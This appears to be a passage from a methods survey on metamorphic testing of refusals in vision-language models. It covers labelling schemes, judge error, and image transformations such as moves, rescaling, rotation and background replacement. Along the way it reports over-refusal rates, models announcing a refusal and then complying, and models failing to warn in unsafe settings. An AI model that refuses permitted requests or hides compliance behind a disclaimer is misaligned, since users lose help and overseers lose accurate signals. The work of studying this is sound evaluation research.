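The choice of scheme can change whether a pair passes or fails. Suppose a user asks a model to describe a photograph of a poster that threatens violence, and the model declines. After the tester puts the photograph on a plain background, the model declines to repeat the threat but describes the poster's colours, layout and surroundings.

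| Scheme | Source | Follow-up | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes; declining any part is a refusal | refusal | refusal | holds |
| Two classes; attempting any part is an answer | refusal | answer | violated |
| Four classes; labels must match | direct refusal | safe completion | violated |
| Four classes; only a change to a full answer is forbidden | direct refusal | safe completion | holds |

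A tester concerned about harmful output needs the scheme in the last row. If the concern is instead that the background determines whether a user gets help, the change is a real inconsistency, and the test should require the labels to match.

Ren and colleagues ran into this conflict because one of their labelling systems counted some safe completions as refusals. They subtracted the safe completions to estimate over-refusal, which removed 12.9 of the 14.5 percentage points for GPT-5-Nano. Recording all four classes is safest because a tester can still merge them later, whereas splitting merged classes would require labelling the responses again.

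Labeling requires written rules for responses that don't clearly fit one class. Li and colleagues label each response by what it does, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) likewise counts a disclaimer followed by the requested harmful content as compliance, and it counts a request for clarification as ambiguous. Suresh and colleagues add a separate flag for responses that both refuse and attempt an answer. Such responses made up 0.8% to 9.1% of the output from their unmodified models.

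A model may also refuse because it cannot make out a small or blurred image, which is not a safety decision. Suresh and colleagues label refusals for lack of visual evidence separately from refusals on safety grounds. Without that distinction, a tester who shrinks an image could mistake the model's failure to make it out for a safety refusal.

### When a policy calls for refusal

When a model switches from refusing to answering, the change is evidence of a safety fault only if the policy called for refusal. Moshood and colleagues based their method, LEST, on this condition. LEST derives tests from the safety claims in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour and safety testing.

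The researchers extracted 178 candidate statements from the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and kept 56 as safety claims. Prompts could test 29 of these, but a change from refusal to compliance would count against only 11. For example, it would not count against the claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", because that claim already allows for some compliance. The benchmark requests covered nine of the 11 claims, and the 19 confirmed changes contradicted six of them.

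Deciding which claims call for refusal was difficult. The three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.457, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One of their matches also looks doubtful. In a passage on a benchmark for biased answers to questions, the system card states that Claude "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues' counterexample is a list of ethnic slurs that the model offered as possibly useful for education or moderation. The list may well be a fault, but the claim may not have been about such requests.

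Where a policy is available, it is a better basis for tests than a system card because it prescribes behaviour instead of reporting it. The OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe permits a broad overview of how car thieves work but not usable instructions. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even the overview. A change from refusal to a general overview therefore breaches the policy only if the user has stated such an intention.

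Before running a test, the tester can list the classes the policy permits for each request. A change between two permitted classes is then only an inconsistency, while a change to a forbidden class is also a policy breach. The tester should count these two kinds of change separately.

### The judge as an instrument with error

Judges make mistakes, and comparing two labels gives them two chances to do so. Suppose there are two classes and the judge mislabels each response independently with probability e. Two responses with the same true class receive different labels when the judge gets exactly one of them wrong. It can be wrong about the source and right about the follow-up, with probability e(1 − e), or the reverse, with the same probability. The total is

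2e(1 − e).

At e = 3%, this is 5.8%, so a perfectly consistent model would appear to break an invariance relation in about one pair in 17. For a one-way relation, only errors in one direction count, which halves the figure to 2.9%.

The judge can also hide a real change by mislabelling one of the two responses. If v is the true violation rate, the observed rate is

v + (1 − 2v) × 2e(1 − e).

With v = 2% and e = 3%, the observed rate is 7.6%, and three-quarters of the apparent violations are false.

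Treating the judge's errors on the two responses as independent is a simplification. If the responses are nearly identical, the judge will probably make the same mistake on both, and the labels will still match. But if the transformation changes how the model writes, for instance by leading it to mention a picture frame, the judge may do worse on the follow-ups, which can increase the number of false violations.

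Recent checks against human labels indicate roughly how large e is. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) compared the language model Kimi-K3's labels with the majority label of three annotators on 200 responses. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 100 responses, which it sorted into full, partial and no compliance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) checked the shared verdicts of two judges against those of one human reader, mostly on responses chosen because they were hard to classify. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested the older GPT-4o, partly on output from models that the researchers had altered internally. The last column of the table applies the formula to each result.

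| Check | Agreement with people | Implied false changes in unchanged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* | 98.5% | 3.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 95.0% | at least 9.5% |
| *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* | 91.0% | 16.4% |
| *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (two classes) | 84.5% | 26.2% |

The samples differ too much to rank the judges from this table. The table does show that even 95% accuracy is poor for detecting small violation rates.

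Labels are less reliable when the classes are finer. With three classes, agreement in the GPT-4o check fell to 81.1%. Li and colleagues' judge was right only 83.1% of the time about whether a refusing model had provided a safe alternative, a distinction close to the one between a refusal and a safe completion. People also find borderline responses hard to classify. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of responses, and the examples they disagreed on were cases of partial compliance.

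Judges can mistake other responses for refusals or miss actual refusals. In the check on hard cases, seven of the eight errors were responses that the judges wrongly counted as declining. The GPT-4o judge missed 22 of the 216 responses that people called refusals.

Compliance with harmful requests seems harder to judge than refusal of harmless ones. When *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared three additional judges with the ones it had used, they agreed on 94% to 95% of labels for refusal of harmless requests, but on only 85% to 91% for compliance with harmful ones. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because judges can make the same mistake.

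*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) recommends a panel of judges from different developers, with a rule such as three votes out of five. This reduces the bias that a model can show when grading output like its own, but a panel can still mislabel responses. Moshood and colleagues used a majority of three judges, and when people checked 135 of the responses that the panel had labelled as compliant, they found that 94 were not.

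### Auditing the judge

An audit compares a sample of the judge's labels with human labels. If refusals are rare, a random sample will contain too few of them. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* solved this by drawing 100 responses that the judge had called refusals and 100 that it had not. To estimate the overall error from this sample, the tester has to weight each half by how often the judge gives that verdict across all responses.

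For a metamorphic test, the sample should include both pairs whose labels match and pairs whose labels differ. Moshood and colleagues checked only the apparent changes from refusal to compliance, and acknowledge that they could have missed real changes the judges overlooked.

The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the judge's error rate precisely. The Kimi-K3 judge made three errors in 200, but a standard 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%. The share of false changes could therefore be from 1% to 8%.

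Neither the judge nor the human annotators should know which response came from which image, because someone who expects a change is more likely to see one. The audit of hard cases shuffled the responses and hid the model's name and the judge's verdict. For image tests, the tester should also remove file names and any mention of the transformation, and have the judge label each response in a separate conversation. If the judge needs to know what the picture shows to recognise a safe completion, the tester can give it the same written description of the source image for both responses.

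Some responses will reveal the transformation anyway, for instance by mentioning the frame. The audit should therefore report the judge's error rate separately for sources and follow-ups. If that rate is much higher for follow-ups, part of the violation rate comes from the judge's errors.

Li and colleagues could not classify 0.5% of their responses because the judge refused to label them. These responses need a human label, since a script that searches the judge's output for the word "refusal" could easily count them as refusals by the model under test.

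## Changes of position and scale

Once the tester knows how far to trust the judge, the next choice is how to change the image. The simplest changes move or resize the content and leave everything in it as it was. Let P(x, a, s) stand for a plain canvas of fixed size that shows image x at position a, scaled by a factor s. The relation requires

D(P(x, a, s), q) = D(P(x, b, t), q)

for any two positions a and b, and any two scale factors s and t, that satisfy the preconditions below. To test position alone, the tester sets s = t. To test size alone, the tester keeps the centre of the image in place.

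The source input here is the photograph already placed on the canvas. If it were the photograph alone, the follow-up would add empty space as well as change the photograph's position, and either could cause a violation.

### Preconditions

After an image is moved or resized, its content must still be complete and legible at the resolution the model receives. Suppose a user asks whether a child can take the medicine in a photograph, and the dose is in small print on the label. If shrinking the photograph blurs the print, a model that answered when given the source image may reasonably ask for a clearer picture. Moving the photograph so that part of the label falls off the canvas has the same effect.

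The request must not refer to place or size. "Rewrite the notice in the top left corner" makes sense for a photograph that fills the frame, but once the photograph moves to the bottom right of the canvas, the top left corner is empty. Similarly, shrinking a photograph of a warning sign can change the correct response to "Is this lettering large enough?"

Moving parts of an image is a valid test only if it preserves the meaning carried by the layout. Suppose a page shows two mushrooms, one poisonous and the other captioned "edible", and a user asks how to cook the edible one. If the tester moves the caption next to the poisonous mushroom, a good model should switch from answering to warning. Order can matter too. A four-panel safety poster might show someone turning off the gas and then opening a boiler, but if the panels are reordered, they could show the boiler being opened with the gas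 still on. Even rearranging a row of four panels into a square could change the order in which they are read, because some readers will go down the columns instead of across.

In both examples the relation fails because parts of the image move separately. It holds if the whole page or poster moves as one block.

### Resizing

Developers limit the size of the images their models process, and by default their software shrinks larger ones, usually without notice. If a screenshot 3,000 pixels wide contains text 30 pixels high, and the software reduces it to 1,000 pixels wide, the text becomes 10 pixels high. If the tester had already shrunk the screenshot to half its width and height and placed it on a canvas 3,000 pixels wide, the text would be only 5 pixels high.

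In general, text of height h in the original reaches the model at a height of

h × s × r,

where r is the factor by which the software shrinks the canvas. If the smallest legible height is m, the scale factor s must be at least m / (h × r). With m = 8 pixels, the limit in this example is 0.8. A tester who forgot about r would set it at 0.27, and the model would receive text less than 3 pixels high.

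The value of r depends on the model and its settings. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for users of the company's Claude models, gives an exact rule. Claude processes an image in patches of 28 × 28 pixels, each of which counts as one token. The software keeps the proportions of the image and finds the largest size at which neither side exceeds a limit and the number of tokens,

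⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉,

stays within a budget (the brackets mean rounding up). According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a companion guide, the limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens from Claude 4.7 onwards, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for other models.

GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and OpenAI lets users choose a level of detail. "Low" fits the image into a square of 512 × 512 pixels, "high" allows up to 2,500 patches, and "original" keeps all but very large images at full size. The table shows how these settings affect a screenshot of 3,000 × 2,000 pixels with text 30 pixels high, again assuming that text must be at least 8 pixels high to be legible.

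| Model and setting | Size received | Text height | Smallest usable scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, before 4.7 | 1,344 × 896 | 13 px | 0.60 |
| Claude, 4.7 and later | 2,352 × 1,568 | 24 px | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 341 | 5 px | none |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | about 1,920 × 1,280 | 19 px | 0.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original | 3,000 × 2,000 | 30 px | 0.27 |

The default level also differs between models. GPT-5.4 uses "high" and GPT-6 Astra uses "original", so rerunning an old test on the newer model without setting the level would change the size of the text as well as the model. Anthropic offers a setting that prevents unnoticed shrinking by rejecting oversized images with an error message.

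Resizing can turn a test of position into a test of size. Suppose the tester pastes a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel photograph, unscaled, into the corner of a 2,000 × 2,000 canvas. Under the limits for older Claude models, the photograph on its own needs no resizing, but the canvas shrinks to 1,092 × 1,092 and the photograph on it to 546 × 546. Under the newer limits, the photograph on the canvas shrinks only to 966 × 966. An older model could therefore break the relation more often only because it received a much smaller photograph.

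Resizing by the software can also undo the change in a test of size. Older Claude models receive a screenshot at 1,456 × 819 pixels whether the original is 3,840 × 2,160 or half that size, 1,920 × 1,080. The relation would hold, but the model would have received almost the same image both times. Shrinking the content within a canvas of fixed size avoids this problem, because the content stays smaller relative to the canvas however the software resizes the image.

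### Tiles, patches and position codes

Some models divide an image into tiles before cutting it into patches. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) describes models that use up to 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, each encoded as 256 tokens. The encoder processes each tile independently, along with a small version of the whole image. An object that lies across the edge of a tile therefore appears whole only in the small version. Moving the photograph can change which objects cross a tile edge.

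Models also differ in how their token count grows with image size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) contrasts InternVL, an open series whose count rises by a whole tile's worth of tokens at a time, with recent Qwen models, whose count rises in small steps. Enlarging the canvas slightly could therefore add hundreds of tokens in an InternVL model but only a few in a recent Qwen model.

*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the grid of patches as a separate cause of instability when an image shifts slightly. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of patch edges using grids of coloured cells, each grid 512 × 512 pixels. They trained a small network to read the colours from the output of two image encoders that use patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network recovered the colours of cells inside a single patch more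 accurately than those of cells that a patch edge cut through. When the grid had 32 × 32 cells, exactly one per patch, it recovered all the colours.

The complete models did much worse, so a model may misreport content that is legible in the image it receives. GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of 6 × 6 grids without an error but none of the 9 × 9 grids, although each cell was still about 57 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the information is lost after the encoder. The task is unusually demanding because one wrong cell makes the whole grid count as wrong, so errors would probably affect a request about a single notice less.

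Models also encode where each patch came from. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes two position codes in the image encoder. One comes from a learned set of positions that the encoder stretches to fit the size of the image. The other, rotary encoding, rotates the numbers that represent a patch by angles that depend on its row and column. The language model then applies its own rotary code for height, width and time. Moving a photograph on its canvas changes the codes for all its patches. Enlarging the canvas changes the stretched code even if the photograph stays in place.

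A tester can partly separate these causes by choosing how far to move the photograph. Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of 16-pixel patches into one token, so a token covers 32 × 32 pixels. Moving the photograph by 32 pixels keeps the same pixels together in each patch and token, and changes only their positions. Moving it by 16 pixels keeps the patches intact but groups them differently, and moving it by 8 pixels also changes what each patch contains. Violations that appear at 8 pixels but not at 32 would suggest that the patch edges are the cause.

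A canvas of 896 × 896 pixels is convenient for comparing several models because it divides evenly into patches of 28 and 32 pixels and into four tiles of 448. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an image of this size takes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. The canvas also falls within the limits for Claude and, except at low detail, for GPT-6 Astra. A photograph of 448 × 448 pixels fits in nine positions at steps of 224 pixels, which is a whole number of patches for both patch sizes. The photograph fills exactly one tile when placed in a corner and overlaps all four when centred.

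### V2R-Bench

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of these changes, V2R-Bench, on 21 vision-language models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. Its 428,000 images, some of them from existing benchmarks, vary the position, size, orientation and surroundings of their content. In the basic tasks, a model must name an object from one of 90 classes or identify which of eight directions an arrow points in.

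For a score M on each variation I_v of an image, Fan and colleagues define consistency as

C = 1 − √((1/N) Σ (M(I_v) − M̄)²),

where M̄ is the average score and N the number of variations. C is 1 when the score never changes. They combine it with measures of how similar the outputs are and with ratings from a model that acts as judge.

All seven models tested were more accurate in the area around the middle of the image than in the middle itself. For arrows, the gap ranged from 1.0 to 8.7 percentage points, and the largest was for Llama 3.2 11B, which scored 27.2% in the middle and 35.9% around it. For objects, the gap was at most 2.9 points, but this is weak evidence because no model named more than about 7% of the objects correctly anywhere in the image.

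Fan and colleagues studied object size most closely in LLaVA, an open model. Its accuracy fell steeply as the object shrank and reached its minimum when the object covered about 1/100 of the image, or a tenth of its width and height. They describe this as a threshold like the limits of human eyesight. A scale test should stop shrinking the object well before that point, because accuracy there is already at its lowest.

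The combined robustness scores need careful reading because a model can score highly by being consistently wrong. Phi-3-Vision identified only 1.5% of objects when their position varied but scored 96.8 out of 100 for robustness, while GPT-4o identified 31.5% and scored 98.3. The results table also gives Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D, two models from different developers, identical robustness scores in seven of eight columns. This looks like a copying error, so the broad patterns are more trustworthy than the individual scores.

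### Later tests of position and size

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, tested five open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which is newer than the models in V2R-Bench. They placed each of 10,000 pictures in every cell of a 3 × 3 grid in turn, filled the other eight cells with unrelated pictures, and asked whether any picture in the grid matched a caption. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B ranged from 68.0% in its worst cell to 76.2% in its best, while that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B varied less, from 80.0% to 84.2%.

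These results do not show that models are generally more accurate at the edges, since another model, Gemma 3n, was most accurate in the centre. It seems safer to test the whole canvas than only the places where some other model was weak. The matching picture was always present, so the correct answer was always yes, and a model inclined to say yes would have looked accurate and stable. The ranges also compare averages, which can hide changed answers on individual pictures.

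Researchers disagree about the cause of this sensitivity to position. Zhu and colleagues found that the encoder's output matched the caption about equally well wherever the picture was. They attribute the sensitivity to the language model, in which each image token can draw only on earlier tokens, whereas tokens in the encoder can draw on the whole image. Adding a summary of the whole image to every token reduced the differences between positions but did not remove them. Fan and colleagues attribute more of the sensitivity to the encoder and to the component that converts its output for the language model. A violation of the relation shows only that the complete system is sensitive to position, not which component is responsible.

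Even much smaller shifts can change a model's answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, with the pixels that left one edge reappearing at the other. They tested eight shifts on each of 560 images. GPT-4o changed its answer after 8% of the shifts and Gemini 2.0 Flash after 7%. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the images and Gemini's for 17%.

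The second pair of figures is higher because each image had eight chances to fail. Reducing images to 90% of their original size on a padded canvas affected only 11% of them for GPT-4o, but that change had fewer versions. The rate per change was 8%, the same as for shifts. Testers should compare rates per pair, or at least use the same number of follow-ups for each relation. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling but did not subtract the disagreement between repeated runs, so noise may account for part of these rates.

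Their results also show why a scale test needs to pad the shrunken image back to its original size. LLaVA-1.5 resizes images to 336 × 336 pixels, so a slightly smaller file gives it nearly the same input. Shrinking the image changed LLaVA's answer in 2% of cases without padding and in about 5% with it.

All of these studies measured recognition, not refusal, and none tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. A model may misread part of a harmful image and still refuse, or recognise everything in two images and refuse only one of them, so the violation rate for refusals can be higher or lower than the recognition error rate. The recognition errors do show that a change of decision after a move may come from misreading. To check, the tester can ask the model in a separate conversation what the image shows, though it may refuse to describe a harmful one, as GPT-4.1 often did in DUAL-Bench. Direct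 measurements of refusal come from Ren and colleagues' changes of rotation and font size in that benchmark, and from tests of blank images of different sizes.

### The order of the request and the images

Moving an image within the prompt is different from moving content within an image. The relation here requires the same decision whether the image comes before or after the request:

D(x, then q) = D(q, then x).

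Swapping the order of the image and the text applies only if the wording fits both orders, so a request about "the picture above" does not qualify. The model processes its input from left to right, so it can use whichever part comes first when processing the second.

Anthropic recommends putting images before text but reports that Claude still performs well with other orders. This advice is about response quality and does not justify a change in whether the model refuses. Suresh and colleagues' results for moved instructions suggest that tests of position or size should keep the order of image and text fixed.

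When a prompt contains several images, the tester can swap them and require the same decision. The request must not refer to a picture by position, as in "the first picture", and the images must not be pages of a document, frames of a video or photographs taken before and after an event. If the prompt calls the pictures "Image 1" and "Image 2", swapping the files under fixed labels changes what each label refers to. Neutral names that move with the pictures, such as "the kitchen photograph", avoid this.

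Existing research gives reason to expect some violations. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which predictions depended strongly on the order of several images. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that when two pictures were joined side by side, open models tended to describe the left one first. A model trained further on Arabic, which runs from right to left, did the same, so reading direction was probably not the main cause. If one picture is harmful and the other harmless, this tendency might affect whether the model begins by helping or refusing, but the study did not test this.

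### Rotation and mirroring

Rotation and mirroring keep all the content but can change what it means. An arrow that points up points down after half a turn, and a 6 becomes a 9. Mirroring reverses letters and swaps left and right, which matters for road signs, clock faces and diagrams of the body. These relations therefore have the additional preconditions that any text that matters must remain readable and that the safety decision must not depend on direction.

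The second precondition is looser than in a test of recognition. If a user asks which way an exit sign points, mirroring the photograph changes the correct answer, but a model should help in both cases. The request can therefore be used to test refusals, though not to test recognition with an invariance relation. But if a diagram shows which way to turn a gas valve to close it, mirroring could make correct instructions dangerous, and a warning would be justified.

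Changes of position and scale are likely to cause recognition failures. OpenAI warns that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text and images, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about rotated images and those under 200 pixels. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that models handled rotation worse than the other transformations it studied, even where they handled changes of scale much better. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated questions that depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, from those that do not, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit. Answers to the first kind changed more often, as they should, but many answers to the second kind also changed.

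In *Do Image–Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied automatic scores for how well a caption fits an image. Changes such as flips, moves, slight rotations and simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 6–9% on average, although people generally judged the altered pairs to be equally correct. This supports treating slight rotations as harmless for ordinary photographs, though the support is weaker for documents, where the text matters more.

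Rotation by anything other than a quarter turn also requires a larger canvas, or the corners are cut off. A photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels needs a canvas of about 1,366 × 1,366 after a turn of 30 degrees. Older Claude models would receive this at 1,092 × 1,092, which shrinks the photograph by a fifth. The source input should therefore be the upright photograph on the same larger canvas. Quarter turns of a square photograph avoid the problem and keep every pixel intact, but the tester must rotate the pixels themselves. Many cameras record orientation as a tag in the file, and Anthropic's software corrects the orientation of images before Claude processes them, so changing only the tag might leave the model with the same upright picture.

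## Changes of background and added image content

Moving or resizing a photograph does not change its content. Other common changes add content around the photograph or remove its background. These are harder to justify as invariance relations, because new content can change what the user is asking for.

### Five operations

Let x ⊕ z stand for image x with content z added. The simplest addition is a plain border b, for which the relation is

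D(x ⊕ b, q) = D(x, q).

The relation for added borders applies if the photograph reaches the model at the same size with and without the border, and if the border has no meaning of its own. The size condition is easy to meet for models with patches of 28 × 28 pixels. A photograph of 784 × 784 pixels with a border 56 pixels wide makes an image of 896 × 896, and the border adds exactly two rows of patches on each side. Borders rarely have a meaning, but in the United States, manufacturers print the most serious warnings about a prescription drug inside a black box. A black border around a paragraph from a drug leaflet could make an ordinary side effect look like one of these warnings, and a more cautious response would then be reasonable.

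A screenshot places the photograph inside a larger scene. An invariance relation is still reasonable if the scene adds no words, people or purpose that bear on the request, and if it is still clear which picture the user means. For example, if a user asks which town a house is in, the model's decision should stay the same when the photograph of the house appears in a phone's picture gallery. If the photograph instead appears in a chat where someone is trying to trace a former partner, the model should be more careful. To separate the effect of the scene from that of shrinking the photograph, the tester can compare two neutral screenshots that show the photograph at the same size and position.

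Placing an unrelated picture beside the photograph requires a one-way relation, because the two pictures together may create a danger that neither shows alone. For example, a user who asks whether a bleach cleaner is suitable for the bath should get a plain answer, but if the second picture shows an acid cleaner, a warning against combining them is justified. The relation therefore allows more caution and forbids only a change from refusal to answer. If the tester has checked that the pictures create no new danger together, the stronger invariance relation applies. The source input should have an empty panel in place of the second picture, so that the photograph is the same size in both inputs.

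Replacing the background keeps the main object and changes its surroundings. The correct response stays the same when a user asks about the breed of a dog and the tester moves the dog from a kitchen to a garden. But if a user asks whether it is safe to light a camping stove "here", the correct response depends on whether the stove is on open ground or inside a tent.

The last operation attaches a blank image to a text-only request. The relation requires the same decision with and without the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this relation with a white canvas and found that models often break it. The relation does not apply to requests that mention a picture, such as "Is there anything dangerous in the picture I attached?" Without an image, the model can only report that the picture is missing, but with a blank one it can answer no.

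| Operation | Relation | Precondition | Valid example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain border | Invariance | Border has no meaning; photograph keeps its size | Grey border around a plant to identify | Black box around a paragraph from a drug leaflet |
| Larger scene | Invariance | Scene adds no relevant words, people or purpose | House shown in a phone's gallery | House shown in a chat about tracing a former partner |
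| Unrelated picture beside it | One-way: refusal must not become answer | Added picture is harmless and gives no purpose for the request | Sunset beside a violent group's recruitment leaflet | Moderator's report form beside the same leaflet |
| New background | None by default; invariance in some cases | Policy gives the setting no role for this request | Dog moved from kitchen to garden, question about its breed | Camping stove moved into a tent, question about lighting it |
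| Blank image added to text | Invariance | Request does not mention an image | White canvas with a question about bicycle chains | White canvas with a question about "the picture I attached" |

### Why background replacement is the weakest invariance

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2024) introduced MSSBench, an early benchmark of requests whose safety depends on the setting. It contains 1,960 request-image pairs, half safe and half unsafe. In one example, a user asks how to practise running, and the image shows either a clear walkway or the edge of a cliff. In another, swinging a baseball bat is fine on a playing field but not inside a store.

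For the 1,200 chat cases, the researchers started from everyday photographs in COCO, a public image collection. They used GPT-4o to propose an activity that would be safe in each scene and a different setting where it would be dangerous. After automatic filtering, they searched the web for pictures of the dangerous settings, and three of them checked the cases by hand. The other 760 cases imitate instructions given to a household robot, and their images come from a simulator or an image generator. One instruction is to turn on a microwave that has a knife in it.

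Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of eight models, averaged 64.0%, where guessing would score 50%. In the chat cases, it responded appropriately to 94.8% of the safe situations and 43.5% of the unsafe ones. Since each chat request comes with both kinds of image, it must have handled both correctly for 38% to 44% of the requests. The open model LLaVA 1.6 scored 99.1% on the safe situations and 1.7% on the unsafe ones, so it helped almost regardless of the picture.

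These models are now two years old, but the benchmark's design still shows the problem with a general invariance relation, which requires the same response whatever the background. LLaVA 1.6 would satisfy that relation on nearly every chat request, while a model that helped on the walkway and gave a warning at the cliff would violate it every time. The correct test here is a change relation, which requires the response to differ between the two backgrounds.

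Zhou and colleagues selected requests for which the setting matters, so MSSBench does not show how often it matters in ordinary use. The chat cases also replace the whole picture, not only the background. In addition, the prompt described the image as the model's own view and placed the user there with it. Without that information, the picture of the cliff could be a holiday photograph, and general advice about running would be harmless. Whether a background matters therefore depends partly on whether the user is in the scene.

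When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a correct written description of the situation, performance improved, especially for the open models. Some of the failures therefore came from not recognizing the danger in the image. Asking the models to judge safety explicitly also helped in unsafe situations, but it made them more likely to classify safe situations as dangerous.

The more recent *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,013 cases of everyday requests about real photographs, in which the text alone does not reveal the risk. In one, a user asks whether a potted plant makes the room look better. The plant is standing on an air conditioner, whose vibrations could make it fall on someone. An editing tool that cut out the plant and gave it a new background would remove the air conditioner and therefore the danger. Whether an object is in the background depends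 on how the photograph was composed, and doesn't show whether the object matters to a safety policy.

Lou and colleagues tested 18 models, which on average gave an adequate warning in 30.65% of the unsafe cases. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 57.2%. The study counted a bare refusal as a failure because the user needed to know about the risk. For requests like these, the correct change is from an answer to a safe completion, which a tester who classifies responses only as answers or refusals could miss.

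The conversation is also part of an image's context. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 752 images from MSSBench with conversations that contain three user messages. In half of the conversations, only the first message differs between the safe and the unsafe version. For a picture of people near a cliff edge, the unsafe version opens with a wish to hurt someone, and the safe version opens with a question about precautions. The later questions about the rocks are the same, but a model should refuse them in the unsafe version and answer them in the safe one. In the other half, the first two messages are identical and only the third reveals the user's purpose.

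A judge model rated the safety of responses to unsafe conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 scored 4.50 when the user stated the harmful purpose at the start and 3.40 when it emerged at the end. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better when the purpose emerged at the end (4.32 against 4.00), so receiving the context later can make a model's responses less safe or more safe. *MCBench* (2026) adds sound, with scenarios whose safety depends on an image, an audio clip and an utterance together.

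Liu and colleagues also used an editing model to make three versions of each image, with a slightly different viewpoint and appearance but the same main objects, layout and dangers, and reused the same conversations with all of them. This material could provide both kinds of metamorphic relation, since the edited images should leave the decision unchanged and the rewritten messages should change it. However, the main results are average scores, which do not show how often a decision changed between an image and its edited versions.

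### When a new background is acceptable

Replacing the background often does not change whether a model should refuse, because the setting is irrelevant to many requests. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that in widely used safety tests with images, the text of the request often reveals the harm by itself, and that models can learn to pass these tests from text alone. If someone explicitly asks for help with fraud, putting a kitchen or garden behind the pictured object does not make the request acceptable. Ren and colleagues could likewise treat new backgrounds as preserving meaning in DUAL-Bench, because their images consist of written instructions and the task is always to describe the image. But a tester has to check that the background is irrelevant to each request, whereas a plain border almost never matters.

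The groups of four cases that He and colleagues built offer a way to do so. They combine two images with two requests and label the risk of each combination. If fᵢⱼ is 1 when image i with request j is risky and 0 otherwise, the interaction is

Δ = (f₀₀ − f₀₁) − (f₁₀ − f₁₁).

In their sling example, the only risky combination is the damaged part of the sling with the request to lift a load. That gives Δ = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, so the effect of changing the image depends on the request. A tester can fill in the same four values for two backgrounds, but a Δ of 0 does not prove that the background is irrelevant. If one background makes both requests risky and the other makes neither risky, Δ = (1 − 1) − (0 − 0) = 0, although the background alone determines the risk. The tester should therefore compare the two backgrounds for each request separately and use Δ only to find cases where a general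 rule would fail.

Comparing risk labels is not quite enough either, because the labels can differ when the correct decision is the same. The policy from He and colleagues requires a warning about lifting for both images, since one shows the damage and the other shows only part of the sling. Annotators should therefore compare the correct decisions.

The labels also depend on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes making unsafe images safe with as little editing as possible, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Under the most permissive policy, the weapon and the camera are both acceptable, so the intended change relation becomes an invariance relation.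 Two of the policies are deliberately extreme, so real policies probably disagree less often.

Another weakness of background replacement is that the editing software can make mistakes. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar et al., 2025) used an image editor to remove only the unsafe feature from each picture. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by hand, which left about one edit in five. In one rejected image, the editor had also altered a flag that should have stayed the same. Newer editors may do better, but replacing a background usually changes far more of the picture than these edits did, so the software has more chances to alter the main object by accident.

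### The one-way relation for added content

Adding an unrelated, harmless picture to a request that warrants refusal should not remove the reason to refuse. For example, if a user shows a violent group's recruitment leaflet and asks for a more persuasive version, a picture of a sunset beside the leaflet does not make the request acceptable.

More formally, let G(x, q) be the set of reasons that the policy gives for refusing request q about image x. If z is unrelated and harmless, every reason remains after the tester adds it:

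G(x, q) ⊆ G(x ⊕ z, q).

A model that rightly refused the original must not answer the version with the added picture z. This resembles the Apollo test, in which extra points off the road must not make obstacles disappear. The added picture may bring further reasons to refuse, as the acid cleaner did, so the set of refusals can be larger with z than without it.

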